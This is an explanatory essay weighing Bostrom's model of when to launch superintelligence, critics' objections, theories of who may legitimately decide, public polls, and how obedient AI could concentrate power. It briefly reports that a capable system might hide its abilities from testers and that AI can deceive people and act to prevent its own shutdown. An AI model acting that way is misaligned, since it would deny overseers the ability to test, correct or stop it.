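A more general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the value of a year of life before and after. If the chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*₀ of 0.025. Launching is better when (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which means

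*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lower row is for readers who find 1,400 years implausible. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and made it no better, launching would still increase life expectancy at any risk of universal death below about 33 per cent. At a risk of 25 per cent, the top of Amodei's range for AI going badly, a gain of only 13 years would be enough to break even. Some experts think the risk is much higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. To break even at that risk, average remaining life would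 have to double to 80 years.

### How long to wait for safety research

Beating "never" is a low bar, since developers could also launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion *g* each year as safety research advances. If the risk today is *p*₀, it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Life expectancy is then highest with a wait of

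*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait if this comes out negative. The table gives some results, with the risk of extinction today along the top.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
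| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint that a reader found in the published table.)

If a launch carries a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in the model one person in forty dies during that year, and each had an 80 per cent chance of benefiting from a launch, so waiting also loses about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so it is best to wait only eight months. Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if research is very fast. Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress.

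If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone falls by 10 per cent a year, developers maximise life expectancy by waiting only until that risk is about 19 per cent, or by launching immediately if it is already lower. Someone who finds a risk that high unacceptable can agree with the calculation and still deny that life expectancy is the right thing to maximise.

The model also overstates the risk of dying while waiting. A constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but most real deaths come late in life, and the 170,000 people who die each day add up to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With that rate in the formula, the best wait in the example rises from eight months to roughly a decade. The 97 per cent threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on the averages, but the case for launching *soon* becomes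 much weaker.

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, and this discounting lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 are worth about 18. The break-even risk then drops from 97 to about 44 per cent, or to about 72 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good. Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Adjusting for this reluctance, with an allowance taken from health economics, makes the best waits before launch somewhat longer.

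### Priority for the worst off

These averages don't show that the interests of old and young people conflict. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain from an immediate launch if the risk were below about 71 per cent, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left would gain only if it were below 25 per cent. The younger person also has more time to wait for the risk to fall.

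*Prioritarians* think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues they should want an earlier launch than the averages suggest, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not survive a delay. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries.

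This conclusion would be reversed if about seventy years made a full life and later years added little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view of ageing because he thinks it confuses age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not establish that a thousandth year would be worth as much as a thirtieth.

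### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom distinguishes the period before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he deliberately defines loosely, from a pause between building it and releasing it. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists, when they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that.

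With these assumptions, the best pause is usually between a few months and a few years. Speeding up development to reach the pause sooner can also be worthwhile. In one scenario, AGI would normally take ten years to arrive and the initial risk is 50 per cent. If the decision-maker could speed up development at will, the best plan would be to get AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", like a ship that hurries to port and then docks carefully. The length of the pause should depend on test results, and he adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

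The advice to pause late depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress at the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains why a late pause is not always best. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and late findings have less time to go out of date, but waiting for those advantages leaves people unprotected against earlier dangers. And if a capable system can hide its abilities from testers, as Häggström warned, the danger may be greatest just as development enters its final stage.

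### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom presents the paper as a partial moral analysis. He sets aside future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status and whether we live in a simulation. He treats the launch as a single event whose date somebody can choose, although nobody actually has that control. A badly designed pause might also do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers. For these reasons, he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

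Leaving out future generations makes a very large difference to how much risk seems acceptable. In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that is far below 97 per cent, or even 33. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should, so better safety techniques might only encourage them to go ahead.

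The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, pointed out that a superintelligence could leave people alive in permanent servitude. A calculation based only on years of life would count that as a success. Giving those years a negative value would fix this, but the tables assume that life after a successful launch is at least as good as life now.

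### One operation on eight billion patients

Launching superintelligence is more like operating on everyone in a hospital at once, when a mistake would kill them all, than like operating on a heart patient who has chosen surgery and risks only her own life. The hospital's patients would include a child with a broken wrist, whose doctors could not justify the operation by showing that it raised average life expectancy in the hospital.

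Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised a related objection on LessWrong that Bostrom's surgery comparison seems to hand the patient's decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final choice but may still want someone to work out the trade-offs, and that the same calculation can inform whoever ought to decide about AI. He also expects that the decision will probably not be made in the most legitimate way, so he thinks it is useful to know which direction to push.

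This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result. A surgeon may be correct that an operation would lengthen a patient's life, but she still has no right to perform it if the patient refuses.

### Children, grandchildren and the survival of the world

Most people want things besides more good years for themselves. Bostrom considers love for others, but thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. But this covers only living people. Kulveit mentions people who want the world not to end, and Häggström cares about future generations. A person-affecting view could count these wishes, since living people have them, but the models don't include them.

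Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more fiercely. He compared the view to being willing to kill others to avoid dying, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible morality, which philosophers can study a piece at a time. He replied to Habryka that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but as Habryka answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

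Another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy dropped from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 per cent. A small average sacrifice therefore makes the launch much safer, but the sacrifice is not shared evenly. In the model, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years and lose everything the launch might have given them.

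Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's thresholds. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects most would think the questioner was on drugs. He offers no survey, and people's first reaction to a strange question is weak evidence of what they would choose after thinking about it. But it would be paternalistic to assume that they would eventually accept the thresholds from Bostrom's model.

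He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" defence, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Kulveit expected others to quote the paper this way, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. The criticism has some force, because the paper states unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate comparison. But Häggström oversimplifies when he describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead. If Irving is right that the risk is 50 per cent, and research reduces it by 10 per cent a year, even Bostrom's basic model implies waiting more than nine years.

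### Who gains and who bears the risk

Everybody would bear the risk of extinction, but some people might never receive the benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, which would justify almost no risk. Bostrom acknowledges that people in the leading country might benefit more than others and leaves the matter outside the paper. But it affects his argument about the worst off, because a poor farmer has a special claim to an early launch only if the treatments will reach her before she dies.

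Average life expectancy can also hide the sacrifice of some people for the benefit of others. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his formula could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A LessWrong reader concluded that the simple model would favour killing 97 per cent of people outright, as long as the other 3 per cent then lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy increases up to a 97 per cent risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. He thought there might also be moral reasons to distinguish deliberate killing from allowing technology to progress, and noted that the reader's scheme would produce very unequal outcomes. These answers are reasonable, but they mean that deciding which risks people may impose on one another requires a criterion other than life expectancy.

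### Other ways to live longer

Framing the choice as superintelligence now or death on the usual schedule leaves out the possibility that researchers could slow ageing with less powerful AI, or without AI. Bostrom allows for this. He thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long. Their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as people now face in less than ten years.

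Bostrom's critics complain that he works out what a breakthrough in ageing research would change without estimating how likely it is. Some also asked why he ignored *cryonics*, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. On LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to delay. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but that very few people want to use them and that research on ageing has been slow. He gave no probabilities. His point about slow progress is fair, but it also supports spending much more on ageing research, which endangers nobody outside the trials. Each year of healthy life gained would reduce what people lose by waiting for superintelligence.

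### Does delay kill people?

*Techno-optimists*, who regard technology as the main source of human progress, often state the case for speed more bluntly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that people will die if AI is slowed down, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant argued that if he dies of cancer because somebody blocked a cure, that person has harmed him. Another answered that he has only missed a benefit, since nobody would sue a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure. The first replied that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Force does make a difference, but a regulator who keeps an untested drug off the market is not a murderer, even if the drug later proves to work. The case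 for blocking a drug is also stronger when it might kill people who never took it.

Delaying superintelligence could save lives on balance, despite the deaths it might have prevented in the meantime. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would allow at most about 62 million preventable deaths, even if superintelligence would have ended all death immediately. With eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of about 0.8 per cent carries the same number of expected deaths. If a year of safety research lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, the delay would save lives on average.

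Other critics doubt the benefits themselves. A superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI just short of AGI, whose medical discoveries would have to go through long trials before they saved many lives. Some people also don't want to live for centuries, particularly those who find value in human limits. The best reply is that the argument does not depend on living that long. By the general formula, a person who wanted no extra years, but whose life would become twice as good, would break even at a risk of 50 per cent. That figure assumes life would become twice as good, and nobody has evidence for that forecast comparable to the evidence that a heart operation works.

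### Would better successors be worth our replacement?

A few enthusiasts would welcome superintelligence even if it replaced us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and thought we would eventually give way to them. More recently Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, has proposed aiming for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. The argument is that humans are valuable because of capacities such as happiness, understanding and love, not because of our species. If machines could have these capacities to a far greater degree, a universe full of them might be better than one full of humans.

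This argument conflicts with Bostrom's because it relies on the value of beings who do not exist yet. On the person-affecting view in Bostrom's argument, those beings have no weight and the deaths of existing people are a pure loss. Someone who uses both arguments has to explain why possible machines count but possible human descendants do not.

The main reply is that being better than someone does not entitle you to take their place. A kinder and more talented family may not evict the family next door, let alone kill them, even if the house would then contain more happiness. The comparison with children supports this, because parents hope their children will surpass them but don't expect to die as a result. There is also no reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious. If it were not, humanity would have given way to something that could not enjoy anything, even if it outperformed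 people at everything.

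## Who has the right to decide whether superintelligence is built

Even if Bostrom's calculations are correct, a company might have no right to act on them, because someone can make a good decision without being entitled to make it. If a neighbour secretly moves your savings into shares and they double in value, he still had no right to invest your money. A parliament, by contrast, is entitled to pass tax laws, so people have to pay a tax even if the law is foolish.

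In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines someone answering a self-appointed expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the same point to proposals for letting a superintelligence govern. Producing better policies would not settle whether it had the right to rule. The objection applies equally to the people who would build it.

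Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* pictures ten young men in a room, wondering whether to flip a switch. The essay asks whether any single company or research group should be able to decide humanity's fate, and adds that the question "nearly answers itself". Most people would probably say no, but that leaves open who should decide instead, and why. Political philosophers disagree about what gives anyone such a right.

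### Four accounts of rightful power

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life. Rawls held that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. On the most basic questions, people also owe one another *public reasons*, meaning reasons that people of a different faith could accept as relevant. The hope of curing cancer is a public reason for building superintelligence, while a belief in humanity's cosmic duty to create "mind children" is not. Rawls also held that a somewhat unjust law can still be legitimate if it comes from a process that citizens can accept.

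The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account much more favourable to experts in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons he already has by obeying the first than by relying on his own judgement. For example, a hiker who wants to get home alive does better to obey a mountain guide. The guide has to base her directions on the hiker's reasons, not on her own wish to finish early. Authority therefore varies from person to person, and Raz thought that a government might lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety. He also allowed that on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself can matter more than deciding well.

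Philip Pettit revived the old republican idea that a slave with a kind master is still not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he explains *domination* as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other person never uses it. That is what troubles people about the secret laboratory whose modest team harms nobody. Pettit proposes control as the remedy, arguing in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that a state is legitimate if its citizens share equally in controlling it through elections, courts and real opportunities to contest what it does. Those who lose a decision should then be able to put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile will set over them. Pettit counted negligent acts as possible interference, so knowingly exposing people to danger should qualify, even if a developer doesn't mean to interfere with anyone.

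In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to participate in that government. Robert Nozick replied with a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice may affect them deeply, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. The principle is more plausible if it covers only people whose own rights are at stake. It then excludes the suitors, because none of them has a right to marry her, but includes anyone the decision might kill, because everyone has a right not to be killed.

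Another difficulty, which Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, is that nobody can know whom a decision will affect before knowing what the decision is. He concluded that everyone whom any possible choice might affect should have a say. Taken strictly, this gives almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. That seems absurd for a town's parking rules, but it fits superintelligence, because extinction would affect everybody. No one person could block the project, because a say is less than a veto.

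### Companies, governments and international bodies

| Account | Company acting alone | Elected national government | Body set up by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Fails: no constitution gives it this power | Can pass for its citizens | Can pass if the member peoples freely agree |
| Raz | Fails on the decision as a whole | Can pass if its regulators judge well | Can pass if states follow its rulings |
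| Pettit | Fails: outsiders cannot overrule it | Can pass for citizens, fails for foreigners | Passes only as far as people control their own governments |
| All affected | Fails | Fails: foreigners have no say | Comes closest |

Rawls left private associations such as churches largely free to run themselves, but their members can leave. Nobody can leave the reach of a superintelligence, which weakens any claim by a company that Rawls's principle does not apply to it because it coerces nobody and holds no political power. Whether eight billion people should face a serious chance of death is also at least as basic as the questions he wanted constitutions to settle. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a milder case that already exists, in which private firms set the norms for speech and visibility online, often outside the institutions that the public recognises, and so create "power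 without recognized authorship".

Companies have their strongest case for deciding under Raz's account, because their engineers know more about their systems than anyone else does. That knowledge might justify deferring to them on a narrow technical question, such as whether a particular test is safe to run. But how much risk is worth taking for a cure depends on what people care about, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. A company also has investors to satisfy, while an authority in Raz's sense has to act on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. Leo similarly denies that technical power brings a right to govern.

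An elected government does better by Rawls's and Pettit's standards, as long as the legislature debates the project openly and courts and voters can stop it. A secret project run by a president's office would fail both standards even in a democracy, because citizens cannot contest a project they don't know about. A one-party state would also fail both. Following a proper procedure doesn't justify every result, because Rawls's constitution also protects basic rights. A project that exposed every citizen to a 10 per cent chance of death might violate those rights even if parliament approved it.

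On Raz's account, governments also have an advantage regardless of their expertise, because they can make rules that restrain everyone. No individual can protect herself from a badly made superintelligence, so each person does better under such a rule. Even someone who knows more than the regulator then has a reason to obey, because the rule protects her only if others obey it too.

An international body could in principle represent everyone at risk. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls treated peoples as equal parties to the agreements that bind them, which supports a treaty over a decision by one country. But an international body need not give people an equal say. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand inhabitants, has the same vote as India, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its action. Pettit has argued that people can control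 such bodies through their governments, but only if they control those governments. People in China, about a sixth of humanity, cannot vote their leaders out. On Raz's account, a body that the most powerful states ignored would have little authority, even if it represented people fairly. The decider that would come closest to satisfying all four accounts therefore does not exist yet.

### The developers' replies

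Developers can say that their work is legal, and that people in a free society don't need permission to do what the law allows. This is a serious reply, because requiring inventors to win public approval first would give officials and majorities power over every new idea. It is strongest when lawmakers have considered an activity and chosen to allow it. But according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), the United States had no federal laws on AI in late October 2026. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Such inaction is weak evidence of permission. Leaded petrol was also legal for decades while it damaged children's brains, and the absence of a ban did not give refiners a right to cause that harm.

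A second defence is that customers choose the products. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that companies earn legitimacy through competition, contracts and accountability to shareholders, whereas a state's legitimacy comes from constitutional order. Customer choice is enough to justify selling toasters, since people who dislike one can buy another and the purchase endangers nobody else. But only the buyer and seller agree to a purchase, and most of the people whom a superintelligence might kill are neither. Markets also give rich people more influence over what is made.

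Customers do not necessarily support building superintelligence either. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 46 per cent used AI tools at least weekly. It also found that 64 per cent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Those figures add up to 110 per cent, so at least 10 per cent of adults must belong to both groups. This means that more than a fifth of weekly users oppose building superhuman AI without that confirmation.

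Voters have decided on some technologies, although, as Aaronson points out, nobody voted on the printing press or the car. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on their first nuclear power station, which was already finished. Just over half voted no, and it never opened. In 1998 about two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected severe restrictions on genetic engineering. These votes are imperfect precedents for superintelligence because each was about using an existing technology in one country, not creating something new that would affect the world. Earlier inventors could also count on governments to add rules once people saw the damage, which may be too late for superintelligence.

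Developers are right that majorities can be mistaken, and the American public knows rather little about AI. In the 2025 survey, fewer than half of adults knew that it can deceive people. Among those who scored highest on the survey's quiz about AI, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. People who already feared AI were likely to score well, because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the gap may not mean that knowledge makes people more cautious. Support for unrestricted development was unusually high among people who work in AI or machine learning, at 52 per cent.

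Even if a majority is badly mistaken, its right to decide does not pass to a company, which can be mistaken too. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's argument that one can accept that experts know more and still reject their claim to political authority. The fallibility of majorities is a stronger objection to the view that a vote could authorise anything it approved, even a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying.

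### Could a national vote bind foreigners?

If Americans voted to build superintelligence after a long and honest campaign, about 96 per cent of the world's population would run the same risk without having taken part. A Kenyan, for example, could not regard the result as bad luck in a system she helped to control. By Pettit's standard, American voters would dominate her, even if they thought carefully about her interests.

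Her complaint has a legal precedent. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Although the smelter was lawful in Canada, an arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to let its territory be a source of serious injury by fumes to another. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody could supply for a catastrophe that has not happened and whose probability nobody can measure.

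A national vote *against* building superintelligence is different, because a country that forbids it on its own territory exposes no foreigner to a new danger and leaves other countries free to decide for themselves. The ban may deprive sick people abroad of a cure, which is a real loss, but countries do not normally owe foreigners an invention they have chosen not to make.

If foreigners trusted a powerful country, they might be content to let it decide. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports whether people in 25 countries trusted each of these powers to regulate AI effectively. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States for the study between January and April 2025. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. At least six in ten trusted the United States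 in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, but people in 14 countries, including most of those in Europe, broadly distrusted it.

Even the Nigerians who trust American regulators have not authorised American voters to risk Nigerians' lives. A national vote could bind at most the country that held it, though it could also give that country's government a mandate to seek agreement with other countries, whose people would need some way to refuse.

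### What the polls have found

Pollsters have asked about superintelligence mainly in the United States and Britain, which together have about 5 per cent of the world's people. Some did so for campaign groups. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports a YouGov poll for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants binding limits on the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, released the results of a Bryson Gillette poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

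Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked a more direct question in late September 2026, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of likely voters recruited through online panels that anyone can join. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey with a better sample, drawn from a randomly selected panel, but it covered AI in general, as did Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do.

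| Source | Place, date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | Britain, January 2025, 2,344 adults | Outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | US, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 30% never; 34% only once safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026, adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly |
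| AI Policy Institute | US, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | No building of smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
| Labow | US, September 2026, 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly; 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US, September 2026, adults | What should US companies do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
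| Mousicos | US, September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |

Almost nobody in these polls wants to go as fast as possible, but the number who want a ban depends heavily on the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute paired some voters' least favourite policies against each other. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved it safe, beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. The same ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 per cent to 21, a 42-point drop in its support. The institute concludes that people were rejecting a lack of regulation more than asking for a ban.

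British answers vary similarly. In the YouGov poll, 87 per cent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 73 per cent support for halting the quick development of superintelligence, and 60 per cent supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people asked whether *companies* should build superintelligence may object to companies building it rather than to superintelligence itself, and the 58 per cent figure does not separate these objections.

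People agree more about who should not decide than about who should. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the YouGov poll only 9 per cent of Britons trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. But 39 per cent of Americans in Labow's survey trusted neither main party to handle AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) also reports little agreement among American voters about who should regulate AI.

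In a 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organisations ranked first, followed closely by national regulators and then by independent scientific organisations. AI companies ranked fourth overall, but first among the least knowledgeable respondents. The top answer is closer to Raz's view than to Pettit's, since it gives the decision to experts whom the public neither elects nor controls.

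### What a poll can show about consent

The Statement on Superintelligence requires "strong public buy-in", which one signatory, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes as "widespread public consent". Polls can measure something like buy-in, but consent is more demanding. A patient can stop an operation by refusing consent, whereas telling a pollster that one opposes superintelligence doesn't stop it from being built. People who tell a pollster they support it also haven't agreed to bear a particular risk, and these polls didn't ask them to weigh, say, a 10 per cent chance of extinction against twenty extra years of life.

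Two thousand poll respondents cannot consent for everyone else, however accurately they represent them. If a poll found 80 per cent in favour, the other 20 per cent would still not have agreed. But polls can count against a claim that the public has quietly accepted the building of superintelligence. A developer who makes that claim has to explain why 58 per cent of American voters oppose it. The developer could fairly reply that many of them might change their minds after hearing the argument that superintelligence could lead to cures for diseases.

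### Citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* is meant to find out what people think after hearing the arguments. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually so that they resemble the population in age, sex and education. The members question experts, discuss the issue for days or months, and make recommendations.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. In November 2025, 40 citizens drew up 20 proposals, and a separate survey covered 734 residents. The assembly discussed AI in general, not whether anyone should build superintelligence, so it shows that ordinary people can work on AI policy but not how they would decide this question. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* describes a proposal for Scotland and the UK, which came from a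 one-day event for interested parties rather than from a citizens' assembly.

An assembly could also include members from several countries, which would give foreigners some say in the decision. An article in Fortune (2023) suggested a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. Its model was the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022, which combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with a website that drew five million visitors. In 2021 a smaller Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change. Choosing people from every continent is therefore feasible, although an assembly of a few hundred would leave many countries unrepresented.

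Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is sympathetic to assemblies but warns that believing in public deliberation in general does not settle which AI questions they should decide. They seem suited to judging whether the possible benefits justify a given risk, because that depends on values as well as facts. To estimate the risk itself, members would have to rely on experts who disagree, and whoever chose the experts could influence the result.

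An assembly's authority would also be unclear. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such groups the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. An assembly without that power may achieve little. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but he immediately rejected some, and parliament weakened others.

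Ireland used a better procedure to decide on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the law in 2017, politicians debated it, and the electorate approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A country could use the same procedure to decide whether to build superintelligence. Its citizens would then have much less reason to complain that nobody asked them, though people in other countries would need a separate procedure.

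## How superintelligence could concentrate power, and whether benevolent use would justify it

A public vote to build superintelligence would be worth little if the owners could ignore the voters afterwards, which they might be able to do even with a fully obedient machine. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) asks both whether people can control AI and who controls the people who control it. If alignment succeeds, a superintelligence gives its owners obedient workers, advisers and soldiers, and it is unclear what would then restrain the owners.

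### Why rulers have needed other people

A king who wants a war needs soldiers, and a manufacturer needs people to run the machines. Both have to keep enough of their soldiers or workers content, because they can desert, strike or do their work badly. Carvalho says that advanced economies built the welfare state, including pensions and public education, to stave off socialist revolution after industrialisation.

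Large projects still take enormous numbers of people. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought notes that Amazon needs 1.5 million people and that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. She argues that leaders have to convince people on this scale that what they are doing is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project suggests that this constrains leaders less than it seems to, since most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, although somebody still had to persuade the physicists.

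AI could remove this limit, and concentrate power, in five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that people do, including the work of soldiers and officials.
2. Anyone with enough money can then buy labour in the form of computing power, and the new workers obey.
3. The owners of AI no longer need other people's cooperation, so a threat to withhold it loses its force.
4. One developer gets far ahead of the others, because its AI improves its AI.
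5. Whoever controls that developer uses the lead to decide matters for everyone, and nobody can stop them.

The first three steps weaken ordinary people, and the last two determine how few people gain power. If only the first three happened, power might pass to a broad class of investors rather than to a single company or government.

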